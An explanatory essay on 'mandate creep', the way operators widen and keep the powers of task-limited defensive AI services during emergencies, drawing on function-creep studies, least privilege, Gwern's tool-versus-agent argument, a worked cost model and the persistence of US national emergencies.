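# Mandate Creep in Task-Limited Defensive AI During Emergencies

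## What a task-limited protective service is and how its mandate can grow

A task-limited service is an AI system that an organisation builds or configures to do one defined job with bounded data, time and powers. One example is a program that can only watch a power company's network for intruders. Some proposals for protecting societies against dangerous technology would divide the work of defence among many such services instead of trusting it to one powerful AI guardian. This arrangement is attractive because each service is limited. In an emergency, however, the operator, meaning the company or public body that runs a service and can change its settings, has good reasons to loosen those limits.

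A service's mandate is everything it has authority to do. Mandate creep occurs when that mandate grows beyond its original purpose without a new decision that weighs the wider mandate as a whole, or when it remains in force after the reason for it has gone. Operators and public authorities are the ones who widen the mandate. Whether an AI system might seize powers for itself is a separate question with its own literature.

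### Services instead of a guardian

The fullest account of bounded services is *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler uses "service" for a task that a system performs for a client, and describes the typical service as delivering a bounded result, with bounded resources, in a bounded time. His standard example is language translation, where the job ends once the system has produced the translated text. He argues that hoarding computers or trying to stay switched on would make a translation system worse at its job. Those pursuits would suit an agent with an open-ended goal, such as keeping a country safe forever, because more resources and a longer running time help with almost any goal of that kind.

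A bounded service can still have broad knowledge and take action. Drexler points out that a translator of chemistry books does better if it knows chemistry. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk that shares its title with the later report, Drexler (2018) counted self-driving cars among the many services that are also agents, since they plan and act in the world. A service is bounded by its job and permissions, and the software underneath may be capable of far more. An operator who runs a service on a general-purpose model can often widen its job by changing a setting or an instruction, with no new engineering.

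Drexler saw three difficulties with a guardian, meaning a single AI that takes control of the world and runs it according to human values. Nobody seems able to define those values in a way that most people would accept. Nobody could build a system that people would trust with the job. And an attempt to take control, open or secret, would probably provoke powerful states to strike first. His alternative starts from the defensive services that already keep order, such as police, military intelligence and arms control. Developers would rehearse attacks and defences against each other, deploy well-resourced security services before anyone needed them, and then keep up surveillance and physical protection. Continuing surveillance and protection doesn't fit easily with the definition of a task-limited service, because a society wants protection every day, whereas a job such as translation ends.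 Somebody therefore has to keep renewing the service or let it run.

The usual argument against bounded services is that a single guardian could react faster than a collection of services under human direction. A reader commenting on Drexler's later essay *the open agency model* raised a different objection, that a developer could also give a single agent a time limit and a budget. That seems right, and it should worry advocates of bounded services, since an operator can remove a service's limits just as a developer can add them to an agent.

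Drexler wrote that organisations using bounded services might well seek power and resources that the services themselves do not need. In the talk, he said he worried less about whether organisations build well-behaved AI than about whether those organisations' own aims fit the general good.

### The four parts of a mandate

A mandate has four parts: tasks, data access, action rights and persistence. Action rights cover what a service may change and whether a person must approve the change first. Persistence is how long the service keeps running and retains its access, stored data and credentials such as passwords.

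In a hypothetical hospital, ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, has infected some of the computers. The hospital switches on a service that may disconnect infected machines on its one network for up to an hour at a time. A technician approves each disconnection, because the machine might be running a scanner or feeding data to an intensive care ward. The table shows one way each part of that mandate could widen.

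| Part of the mandate | At the start | After one widening |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Find machines that the attack has infected | Also look for staff who steal data |
| Data access | Traffic records from the hospital network | Also the contents of staff email |
| Action rights | Disconnect a machine for up to an hour, with a technician's approval | Disconnect without asking |
| Persistence | Run until the attack is over, then lose all access | Stay on after the attack |

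Each change has a sensible reason behind it. The attackers may have had inside help, malicious email may have let them in, technicians can't approve disconnections while they are asleep, and attackers come back. Each change also makes others more likely. Someone looking for insider theft will soon find traffic records inadequate and want to read the email. Unlike an attack, theft by staff has no clear end, so the new task removes the obvious point for switching the service off. A service that runs for months sends many requests for approval, most of them routine, and the technician who answers them at three in the morning starts to favor automatic disconnection. The hospital ends up with a permanent system that reads staff email and cuts people off the network without approval, though nobody may ever have proposed such a system.

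### Function creep and its neighbours

Scholars of surveillance call much of this function creep, meaning that a system acquires uses beyond the one that justified building it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) found that although the term was common in their literature, nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. It defines function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing ...". "Proper activity" means what the system is supposed to do. The change is "imperceptibly transformative" when it looks like more of the same while the system becomes different in kind. People could reasonably contest such a change, but they get no occasion to. Koops distinguishes creep from innovation on the grounds that, in creep, those responsible do not sufficiently acknowledge that the change calls for discussion.

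*Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) traces how the Danish police DNA database grew beyond its original mandate. Denmark set up the database in 2000 for a short list of serious crimes, including homicide, sexual assault and arson, after six years of political debate in which nobody mentioned burglary. That autumn the police on the island of Bornholm faced a wave of burglaries. A new laboratory technique could produce a DNA profile from saliva on cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles, which burglars tended to leave behind. The law forbade the police to register known burglars but allowed them to register unidentified traces from any crime scene, so they stored the traces and compared each new suspect with them. One early suspect matched four stored profiles and eventually faced 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other districts copied the method, and Copenhagen's police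 used it against hashish dealers. By 2004 unidentified burglary profiles far outnumbered all other profiles in the database combined. In 2005 Parliament changed the law to let the police register burglars.

By this account, the police followed the letter of the law throughout, so a check for rule-breaking would have found nothing. Bøge and Lauritsen also insist that creep is never automatic, because people have to align laws, techniques and other people, and sometimes they fail. A plan to link the DNA databases of the European Union's member states by August 2011 ran into incompatible profiles and home-made software, and the network was still only partly working about five years later. Such technical obstacles protect a database more than a modern AI service, whose operator may need only an administrator's password to expand its use.

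In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Arif Kornweitz, a researcher on AI and humanitarian ethics, argues that the idea of creep is misleading because developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so new uses are part of their normal operation. For instance, a system that controls entry to company grounds can later record attendance and then check whether workers wear face masks. This description is hard to fault, and it fits services that run on general-purpose models even better than the systems Kornweitz had in mind. But it gives an operator no way to tell a good change from a bad one. If repurposing is normal, a new use proves little by itself, and the operator has to look at how somebody decided on it.

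A service can keep its purpose but lose its safeguards. The concept of function creep misses this change, which matters a good deal in emergencies. Markus Naarttijärvi calls it "safeguard rollback" in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). A 2007 Swedish law let the security service watch people preventively if there were particular reasons to assume that a specific person would commit certain grave crimes. An evaluation found that standard hard to meet in practice. From 2015, a "significant risk" was enough, and the threshold fell further for anyone who belonged to, or acted for, a suspect organisation. The law's aim hardly changed. Dropping the technician's approval in the hospital is the same type of change. The service still disconnects infected machines, so an observer looking for new functions would see none.

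Two other everyday terms each cover part of the problem. Mission creep, a phrase from military operations, is the slow growth of an undertaking's aims. It describes the hunt for thieving staff well, but not a service that pursues its old aim with more data and fewer checks. Privilege creep, a computer security term, is the build-up of access rights that an account no longer needs, usually because someone granted them for a past job and nobody removed them. It covers the service that keeps its passwords after the attack, but not a new task that needs no new permission, such as searching the same traffic records for signs of a disloyal nurse.

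### Least privilege and emergency override

The standard remedy for privilege creep is least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions needed for the present task. The *least privilege* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes restricting access to the minimum necessary for "assigned tasks". Organisations have to keep applying the rule as jobs change, so a NIST requirement set out in CSF Tools' *03.01.05* requires them to review privileges at a set interval and remove any that are not needed.

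For the hospital, this would mean access to traffic records but not to email, and a power to disconnect machines but not to delete files. Least privilege limits access to what an "assigned" task requires, but it does not limit which tasks can be assigned. Once the hospital assigns the service the task of catching thieves, reading staff email may well be the minimum necessary, and an auditor who compares permissions with tasks will find no violation. *Least Privilege* (2025), a standard from New Zealand's cyber security agency, the NCSC, comes a little closer to addressing this problem. It ties permissions to "pre-approved functions", which at least prompts readers to ask who approved the function, and when.

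Strict permissions can also do harm in a crisis, so careful operators prepare an emergency override, a way to exceed normal permissions that leaves a record for later review. Hospitals use such overrides for patient records. A doctor in an emergency department can open a stranger's file but has to give a reason, and someone checks afterwards. The hospital's security service could have a similar arrangement for nights when no technician answers. Such an override is part of the original mandate because the hospital planned it in advance. It becomes creep if staff start using it every night and nobody reads the log.

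### Telling creep from justified change

Some widening of the mandate is clearly right. If ransomware is spreading between hospital wards faster than technicians can respond, automatic disconnection may save lives. In project management, where the problem is milder, Designing Buildings' *Scope creep* distinguishes a controlled and documented change of scope from work that a client requests verbally, without proper assessment. For protective services, the distinction depends on who decided to widen the mandate, on what evidence, for how long, and whether anyone can reverse the decision.

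Suppose the hospital's director and its head of intensive care agree to drop the approval step for 48 hours, after which the old setting returns automatically. They have a log showing that nine machines caught the infection while requests were waiting for approval. Their change is justified even if it later proves to have been a mistake, because the test is about how people made the decision, not whether it was a good one. Now suppose a contractor changes the same setting at night, on a hunch, and tells nobody. The service behaves identically in both cases, but only the contractor's change is mandate creep.

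The decision should not rest with the people whose work it makes easier. In 2012 Sweden allowed its law enforcement agencies to authorise their own collection of telephone and internet metadata (records of who contacted whom, when and from where). Prosecutors took over that power in 2019, after a ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice, but the Verfassungsblog essay suggests that even prosecutors may not be independent enough. On Bornholm the local police made the decision, began using the method before there was evidence that it worked, and set no end date. The practice could formally be reversed, but by the time Parliament considered the matter, police forces across the country relied on it for their burglary work.

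Some parts of a mandate are also harder to reverse than others. A technician can reconnect a machine in a minute, but ending a service's access to staff email doesn't erase what its operator has already learned from it. Widening data access therefore needs a stronger case at the outset than a change that an expiry date can undo.

A mandate can creep even when all four answers are satisfactory at every step, if each decision takes the previous one as its baseline. Sweden's first preventive surveillance law, from the 1970s, applied to foreigners whom the state wanted to deport as terrorists but could not, usually no more than three people a year. Committees in the late 1980s refused to extend it to anyone else. When the government did extend such powers in 2007, it cited the old law as proof that the new one was not unprecedented. A hospital board that compares each request with last month's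 settings will find every request small. It has to ask the four questions about the whole current mandate and compare that mandate with the service it first agreed to switch on.

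## Why operators widen a mandate in an emergency

A hospital board could ask all the right questions about its security service and still vote to stop requiring the technician's approval. In a crisis, there are often good arguments for this. The attack may move faster than anyone can review it. Managers also expect blame if they hold back, while much of the harm from wider powers falls on patients and staff. Competitors may also be working with fewer limits.

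### Attacks faster than human review

Some attacks spread too fast for a person to approve each response. SQL Slammer, a self-copying program, or worm, released in 2003, doubled the number of infected systems every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable one in under ten minutes. If something spread at that rate inside a large hospital, the number of infected machines would grow about 130-fold in the minute a technician took to approve the first disconnection.

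In 2026 several security specialists argued that AI would give this kind of speed to attackers who can also plan. Kevin Mandia, former head of the security firm Mandiant, told Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, that a human intruder types a command and waits for the result, whereas AI agents work on hundreds of threads at once and follow up within microseconds. In the same interview Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies, said that AI developers had a backlog of thousands of software flaws that they lacked the capacity to verify or patch. Others questioned the defender's approval step. Nichols (2026), in *AI is Already Powering Cyber-Attacks. Can it Power Cyber Defense?*, argued that defenders cannot respond effectively if they depend entirely on "human-scale review cycles". A week later Aubley (2026), in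 *Autonomous AI Defense*, wanted to take AI "off the leash". By September the argument had reached general business news. Sinkewicz (2026), in *AI expert warns ‘machine-speed’ cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses*, reported that the security expert Yagub Rahimov had made it, though he added that there was no need to panic.

Many of the people who make this case also sell the remedy. Mandia founded Armadin, an AI security company, and Nichols runs the security business of the software vendor Elastic. Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks* (2026) warns that AI speeds up the discovery and exploitation of flaws "to machine speed", then presents a defence made from Microsoft's own security products and cloud. That doesn't make the warning false. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency with no product to sell, judged in December that frontier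 AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations" (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026). But a vendor of automated response has a reason to describe the problem as slow response, and its customers may hear less about prevention.

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, rejects the vendors' case. He argues in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), the source of the Slammer figures, that attackers automated their work decades ago. The Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet within a day in 1988, and WannaCry spread to between 3 million and 16 million computers without human help. Generative AI is slow by comparison, he says, since WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time a chatbot takes to answer "hello". He also argues that familiar defences prevent even the fastest attacks without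 AI.

His history is hard to dispute, but it is also evidence against relying on human approval. If worms spread faster than technicians could respond in 2003, the hospital's approval step would never have stopped one. His argument weakens even more the idea that the solution must be a more autonomous AI service, since a fixed rule that blocks a dangerous kind of traffic in advance could also stop a worm, with a much narrower mandate.

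It is also unclear how much AI has increased the number of attacks. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, but Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. An operator who loosened a defensive AI's limits that summer was therefore acting mostly on a forecast. Keeping the limits also has drawbacks. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cyber security agency, told Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, that companies can constrain what AI agents have permission to do, but that such controls "inevitably involve trade-offs in capability and speed". He considers these trade-offs worthwhile,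 but an operator in the middle of an attack feels them more than he does.

### Blame, and harm that falls on others

Fear of blame may lead managers to widen an AI's powers during an attack. A manager who keeps the approval step and loses the hospital's records has to defend that decision. If the manager drops the step and the attack fails, there is little to explain, and nobody will know whether the attack would have failed anyway.

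The best testimony on blame suggests that it can also discourage operators from widening a mandate. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers do. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm. Defenders act on live systems, where a patch can take down remote access and a new firewall rule can break a business function, and they often can't tell whether an action worked. So a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. As Martin reports, Chismon wrote that to some board members a botched defence that stops the company's computers looks much like a successful attack, except that they can ring the defender and shout. The NCSC is nevertheless building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents meant to defend British networks.

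Both accounts can be right at different times. In an ordinary week, any outage is the defender's own doing, and fear of blame restrains automation. During an attack, systems are failing anyway, so one more outage attracts less notice, and people remember a failure to act. This is a plausible conjecture about how boards behave. If it holds, a crisis changes which mistake could get a manager fired, even when it doesn't change the merits of the decision.

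The operator pays for little of the harm that wider powers do. If the service wrongly cuts off a scanner, patients wait, and if it reads staff email, staff lose their privacy. Those harms barely appear in the hospital's budget, but a ransom payment does. In constitutional law, Cole's *No Reason to Believe* (2008) makes a similar point about governments. Cole doubts that the executive will give enough weight to people's liberty, because they rely on it so heavily for their security, and wants judges to review what it does. The same doubt applies to a hospital's security department, even when it acts in good faith.

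### Rivals with fewer limits

A trading firm that has a person check each trade competes with firms that don't. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, generalises from such cases. A tool AI works out an answer and shows it to a person, who decides what to do, while an agent AI acts on the answer itself. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had pointed out that both first calculate the best action and differ only in whether they then display it or carry it out. Karnofsky found this reassuring because developers could choose the display version. It also means that an operator can turn many tools into agents by letting them carry out the action instead of displaying it, as the hospital does when it drops the technician's approval.

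Gwern's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, which holds that the speedup from improving one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If human oversight takes half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the overall speed. So the faster the machine gets, the more an operator gains by removing the person. Suppose the hospital's service takes five minutes to identify an infected machine and the technician takes another five to approve the disconnection. Dropping the approval halves the response time. If an upgrade then cuts identification to one second, dropping the approval makes the response about three hundred times faster.

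People may also become worse overseers as the machine improves. Gwern's essay describes "advanced chess", in which a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a mouse slip, increasingly decided games, and the humans' role shrank largely to preparing openings. Gwern also saw signs that work pressure was leading overseers of American military drones to approve decisions without proper review. The chess example transfers poorly to a hospital because the player and the program both have full information about the board, while a technician may know that a certain machine is running a scanner when the service lacks that information.

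Agents have an advantage in thinking too, according to Gwern, since they can choose which data to collect and what to test. AlphaGo learned to play Go at a professional level from records of human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself. This creates pressure to give a protective service more data as well as freedom to act, because a detector that can request extra logs will probably catch more intruders than one with a fixed feed. Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can match any tool and sometimes beat it, since it can always decline to act and simply answer. The proof assumes that the agent learns when not to act, as Gwern concedes, and it compares only performance, while a hospital also has to consider the wards that the agent cuts off while it is learning.

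Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of disaster may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". The main reply is Drexler's 2019 report on AI services, which Gwern's reading list summarises as arguing that narrow AI tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency. Drexler's translation example suggests why, since the customer pays only for the translated text. Criminals' buying habits lend the reply some support, because criminals often choose narrow products even though no regulator restrains them. MalwareTech reports that most attackers have not adopted generative AI so far, and that they usually buy specialised criminal services because those work better and take less effort.

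The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Gwern's economic argument is mainly about who approves an action, while Drexler's is about how broad and open-ended the job is. A service that can disconnect machines for up to an hour without approval can match a rival's speed and still have no access to email. Competition therefore gives the hospital a strong reason to stop requiring approval and some reason to provide more data, but much less reason to have the service look for thieving staff or to leave it running permanently. Drexler's reply is weakest on cost, because when a service runs on a general-purpose model, the operator has already paid for most of what an extra task needs, so keeping the service narrow no longer saves much money.

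### A worked illustration

A small model shows how these pressures combine. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. A hospital group is deciding whether to widen its security service's mandate. The chance of a serious attack within a year is p, the loss from such an attack is L, and r is the share of that loss that the wider powers would avert. The yearly benefit is

B = p × L × r

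The group itself bears a running cost c. Patients, staff and others bear a harm e each year, to which the group gives a weight w, where 0 means that it ignores the harm and 1 means that it counts the harm as its own. The net gain per year, as the group sees it, is

G = B − c − (w × e)

Widening also has a one-off cost K, which covers engineering, legal advice and winning over people who object. The group looks one year ahead, so it widens the mandate if G is greater than K. After that, it keeps the powers as long as G is above zero, because giving them up would not recover K.

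Let L be 200 million dollars, r 0.4, c 1 million, e 10 million, w 0.2 and K 5 million. The table gives the results in millions of dollars a year, before subtracting K.

| Stage | Chance of attack | Benefit B | Net gain as the group counts it (w = 0.2) | Net gain with others' harm counted in full (w = 1) | What the group does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 5% | 4 | 1 | −7 | Leaves the mandate alone |
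| During the crisis | 50% | 40 | 37 | 29 | Widens it |
| After the crisis | 5% | 4 | 1 | −7 | Keeps the wider powers |

The chance of attack and the group's arithmetic are the same in the first and last rows, but the group acts differently because it has already spent K. With these numbers, it adopts the powers once the chance of attack passes 10 percent and gives them up only when the chance falls below 3.75 percent. Between those two thresholds, it keeps whatever arrangement it has.

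Widening the mandate during the crisis was right even with everyone's harm counted in full, because the gain of 29 million far exceeds the one-off cost. Keeping the powers afterwards is wrong by the same measure, because the group gains 3 million a year after its running cost while other people lose 10 million. The group counts only 2 million of that loss, so it still sees a net gain.

Each pressure changes part of the sum. An attack that outruns approval raises r, and AI in the hands of attackers raises p. Fear of blame for a botched defence works like a higher c, while a company losing customers to faster rivals can add the lost business to B. After the crisis the margin is thin, so fairly small changes would end the powers. They would end if c rose above 2 million, if w rose above 0.3, or if better prevention of the kind Hutchins recommends cut r below 0.3. None of these changes would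 stop the group from widening the mandate during the crisis.

This result depends on the one-year horizon. A group that looked six years ahead would weigh 6 million in gains against the 5 million cost and widen the mandate without a crisis. The model also assumes the group knows the chance of attack, which a frightened board may not.

### Panic, recalculation and opportunity

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American civil libertarians attributed the growth of government powers to fear. On this panic theory, frightened people support unwise and excessive measures, and courts should check those measures by holding the government to the normal constitutional rules. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that the theory is badly flawed. They grant that officials panic but find little evidence that constitutions or other laws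 can make frightened people choose as they would if calm. They add that fear is often the correct response to a threat.

The best example in *Emergencies and Political Change*, Posner and Vermeule's (2004) reply to the law professor Mark Tushnet, is airline security. The September 11 attacks showed that existing procedures wrongly assumed hijackers would not be willing to die and could not fly the aircraft. They also showed that better security might save thousands of lives, rather than the hundreds people had assumed. Support for stricter measures could therefore come from what Posner and Vermeule call "a simple recalculation of costs and benefits".

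The crisis row of the table supports their view. The hospital group in that row is calm and knows the correct probability of attack, and it widens the mandate because doing so is best for everyone. A rule preventing this would have cost $24 million in the first year, after allowing for K. Panic is therefore not the only reason operators widen mandates.

A recalculation has to work in both directions, however. When the chance of attack falls back to 5 percent, a full count of everyone's costs tells the group to give the powers up, and the group, which is as rational as before, keeps them. So a good defence of widening is no defence of what happens afterwards. (Whether governments' emergency powers do outlast emergencies is a separate dispute, in which Posner and Vermeule argue that their opponents have no mechanism to explain it.)

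The decision to widen a mandate also depends on whose costs the group counts. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in emergencies and asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. The equivalent test in the model is to compare the group's choice with the one it would make at w = 1, if it counted everyone's costs in full. When the chance of attack is between 10 and 20 percent, the group widens the mandate but would not do so at w = 1. Posner and Vermeule believe that the interests of leaders and populations converge during emergencies, which would bring w closer to 1. They are thinking of wars in which a government needs its people's taxes and soldiers and must offer something in return. A hospital can read its staff's email without offering them anything, so a low w seems the safer assumption for operators of protective services.

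Panic can still do lasting damage. Suppose the chance of attack rises only to 8 percent, but a frightened board believes it is 50 percent and widens the mandate. This is a mistake even by the board's own standards, because the true gain of 3.4 million a year doesn't cover the one-off cost within its one-year horizon. Once the fear passes, the board sees the true figure but keeps the powers, because the cost is already spent and the gain continues. To distinguish this from a sound recalculation, an outside investigator would need to know what evidence the board had for its estimate at the time.

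Posner and Vermeule think fear is as likely to make people notice dangers they had ignored as to make them exaggerate dangers. Fear must sometimes help in this way, but their reply gives no figures to show that the two effects are equally common. They also doubt that rules can control panic, but rules can be useful even if they can't. Emergency room doctors and nurses follow protocols written in calmer conditions. The protocols don't make them less afraid, but fewer of their decisions depend on staying calm.

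Tushnet (2004), in *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies*, suggests a third explanation: emergencies loosen political constraints, so officials can enact policies they already wanted. This can happen without fear or new information. In the model, it is a fall in K. The chance of attack stays at 5 percent, but people who used to object now let proposals pass, and the group widens the mandate once K drops below 1 million. When everyone's harm is counted in full, the added powers result in a loss of 7 million a year from the first day.

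Posner and Vermeule agree that emergencies make new policies possible, and argue that the results are often good. They cite the emancipation of American slaves in the Civil War, social security in the Great Depression and votes for women after the First World War. Some worthwhile changes fail in normal times only because the resistance is too strong, and a crisis can let them through. But emancipation and the vote gave power to people who had lacked it. These examples do little to support widening a protective service's mandate, which gives more power to an operator that already has plenty, often over people with no say in the decision.

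## Whether emergency powers outlast the emergency

The hospital group in the worked illustration kept its security service's wider powers after the danger had passed. Lawyers and economists have long disputed whether real governments do the same. The ratchet effect is the claim that government powers grow in each crisis and do not fully shrink afterwards.

### Higgs's ratchet

*The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs, 2009) sets out the best-known version of the claim that emergency powers outlast the emergency. This version goes back to Higgs's 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. Higgs is an economist at the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, and he plainly wants smaller government. His model divides each episode into five phases: normality before the crisis, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and normality after the crisis.

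The model allows for real cuts in the retrenchment phase. There is a ratchet if power still ends up higher than it would have been had it kept growing at its old pace. Suppose an index of a government's power stands at 100 and normally grows by 2 percent a year. A five-year crisis pushes it up to 180, and then it falls back to 125. Without the crisis it would have reached about 110, so the ratchet accounts for the other 15 points. If it had fallen back to 108, the government would have more power than before the crisis, but there would be no ratchet because 108 is below the 110 it would have reached anyway.

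Higgs explains each phase by what ambitious people do during it. In normal times, almost every important proposal has organised opponents, and most stall. Officials and interest groups use these years to draft plans too big to pass yet and to get the public used to them. When a crisis comes, people demand that the government "do something" but seldom know what, so officials reach for the plans they already have. His example is the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, mostly a collection of provisions that the Department of Justice had long wanted. Interest groups stop blocking one another's plans in return for getting their own passed, and anyone who asks for time to weigh the drawbacks looks obstructive.

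In the maturity phase, the people who run the new programmes defend them and enlarge their budgets, while the public adapts. Higgs recalls that the young men he knew in the 1950s saw military conscription much as they saw drunk drivers, as a bad thing that sometimes happened to people, and that none of them organised protests.

Whether there is a ratchet depends on the retrenchment phase. By then, a programme often has what Higgs calls an "iron triangle" around it: the legislative committees that fund it, the bureau that runs it and the private firms or groups that profit from it. Each has a lot to lose if the programme ends, whereas the benefit of ending it is spread thinly over the public. People also fight harder to keep a benefit than they fought to get it. An agency can also survive by taking on new work. The War Finance Corporation directed capital to American war industries during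 the First World War and financed farm exports to Europe afterwards. The Emergency Fleet Corporation kept building merchant ships after the armistice and then became a government-owned shipping line.

The changes that outlast an emergency are partly in public opinion and partly institutional. People who believe the government handled the crisis well trust it with more the next time. Higgs ranks the institutional gains by how useful they are to someone exploiting a crisis. New staff rank lowest, followed by new policies, agencies and statutes, with court decisions at the top. President Nixon created the Federal Energy Office in response to the energy crisis of 1973. The office had a statutory basis by 1974 and had grown into the Department of Energy by 1977.

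Later work extends the model to overlapping crises. Hall (2025), introducing a symposium on the ratchet, describes a paper by Christopher Coyne and Hall that applies the idea of "compounded" crises to American nuclear weapons. Retrenchment needs a quiet period, but a second emergency can arrive before the cuts from the first have begun, and cyber security may never have a quiet period.

### The search for a mechanism

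Posner and Vermeule reject the ratchet theory, which holds that executive powers rise in an emergency and don't fall afterward. Civil libertarians use the theory to argue that judges who defer to the executive in a crisis overlook the lasting damage. Posner and Vermeule's main objection is that the theory has no mechanism that lets powers rise and also stops them from falling. They also find it implausible that people would keep consenting to wider powers without noticing that those powers are never given back. They accept that executive power has grown, but think long-term changes in technology and population explain this better than a string of emergencies. They add that individual rights may have grown too, which believers in the ratchet tend to ignore.

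It is fair to ask for a mechanism, because a legislature that can grant a power by majority vote can usually withdraw it the same way. Something has to make withdrawing the power harder than granting it. Higgs's iron triangle explains this well for programmes that pay somebody, but less well for lost legal protections. Farmers will defend a farm subsidy, but few people earn their living from the power to search a house without a warrant, although the police may value it. Posner and Vermeule are writing about constitutional protections, while Higgs is writing about the size, scope and power of government as a whole, so the iron triangle could be a good account of budgets but a poor one of rights.

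Cole's doubt about the executive, which corresponds to the low w in the hospital model, would explain why a government wants to keep a power the public no longer needs, but not why legislators and judges let it keep that power.

In the United States, a president can declare a national emergency more easily than Congress can end one. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) describes how this came about. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to limit the president's use of emergency powers. A president could declare an emergency alone, and Congress could end it by a resolution that did not need the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional. Since then, Congress has needed a two-thirds majority to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. This is the kind of mechanism Posner and Vermeule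 asked for, though it covers only one class of powers, and presidents can still end emergencies themselves.

Their rival explanation is harder to rule out. American military spending was about 1 percent of GDP in the 1940 fiscal year and more than 40 percent at the peak of the Second World War. When Germany and Japan surrendered, hundreds of generals and admirals faced early retirement, and military leaders argued that the Soviet threat required a much larger force than that of 1940. Higgs treats this argument as a standard way of saving a budget, but he does not deny that the Soviet Union threatened many Europeans and Asians. A country facing a new danger would have kept more troops even if its generals had been selfless. The spending figures fit both explanations, and nobody can observe how large the armed forces would have been without the war, which one would need to know to tell them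 apart.

### The national emergencies still in force

The National Emergencies Act at least leaves a dated record of when each emergency began and how it ended. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations. On 24 June 2026, 47 of them were clearly in force and 33 had ended. Another four seem never to have been renewed or formally ended. The status of the remaining seven is unclear. They include three from February 2025 that were used as the basis for tariffs and for which the list shows no renewal. Even careful counts can therefore differ by several emergencies.

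| Age on 24 June 2026 | Emergencies in force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over 30 years | 5 | Iranian government property (1979) |
| 20 to 30 years | 7 | The September 11 attacks (2001) |
| 10 to 20 years | 12 | North Korea (2008) |
| 5 to 10 years | 10 | Technology supply chains (2019) |
| 1 to 5 years | 10 | Energy (2025) |
| Under 1 year | 3 | Venezuelan oil revenue (2026) |

The middle one by age, with 23 older and 23 younger, concerns malicious cyber activity and dates from April 2015.

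These figures exaggerate how long emergencies last, because they include only those still in force. Of the 41 emergencies that presidents had declared by 24 June 2006, 28 had ended twenty years later, 12 were still in force and one had not been renewed. But at least ten of the 28 dealt with a subject that a later emergency, still in force, also covers. For example, presidents declared and revoked five successive emergencies to continue export controls before declaring a sixth in August 2001, which is still in force. Three emergencies on weapons proliferation were replaced, directly or through successors, by one declared in November 1994 that also remains in force. At most 18 of the 41 therefore ended outright.

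The age of an emergency does not prove a ratchet either. Nearly all the emergencies in force are the legal basis for sanctions, under a statute that lets the president block foreign property and trade after declaring an emergency. Diamond notes that presidents now use this statute as a "standard tool of foreign policy". The North Korea emergency dates from 2008, and that country's government is still in power. Sanctions that last as long as the conduct they respond to may be what everyone intended.

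Better evidence comes from emergencies that stayed in force after their original measures changed or ended. In 2003 President Bush declared one to protect a development fund for Iraq. President Obama ended the order's substantive provisions in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and presidents were still renewing it in May 2026. The Venezuelan emergency of 2015 was first used to block certain people's property and keep them out of the United States. Ten years later President Trump used it to put tariffs on countries that imported Venezuelan oil. In April 2025 he declared another emergency, over trade deficits, to impose global tariffs. The Supreme Court held in February 2026 that the emergency statute did not allow them, and the president signed an order ending certain tariff actions. A month later he renewed the trade emergency for another year.

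### Why yearly renewal rarely ends one

Under the Act, each of these emergencies expires on its anniversary unless the president renews it, so ending one should require no action. An emergency over Russian uranium expired this way in June 2013, but a new declaration had already been protecting the same property for a year. In early 2018 one of the Iranian emergencies technically lapsed for two months because the renewal notice came late, then continued as before once the notice appeared.

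A president can renew an emergency simply by publishing a notice in the government's official journal, without fresh evidence or the agreement of any outside body. Presidents issue these notices in batches. On 24 March 2026, President Trump renewed four emergencies, on South Sudan, cyber attacks, Russia and trade deficits. Diamond points out that Trump renewed the energy emergency in January 2026 without adding any explanation.

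Ending an emergency can mean giving up more than its current uses, because a declaration opens up nearly 100 statutory powers for which the law sets no other meaningful condition, and some may be useful in ways nobody has yet thought of. The energy emergency shows how far those uses can stray from the stated reason. It rests on a claim that the country produces too little energy, and agencies have used it to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews. A shortage of energy can't explain both these policies and the administration's effort in the same period to block wind power. The administration's hostility to renewables contributed to the loss of at least 26.5 gigawatts of planned wind capacity.

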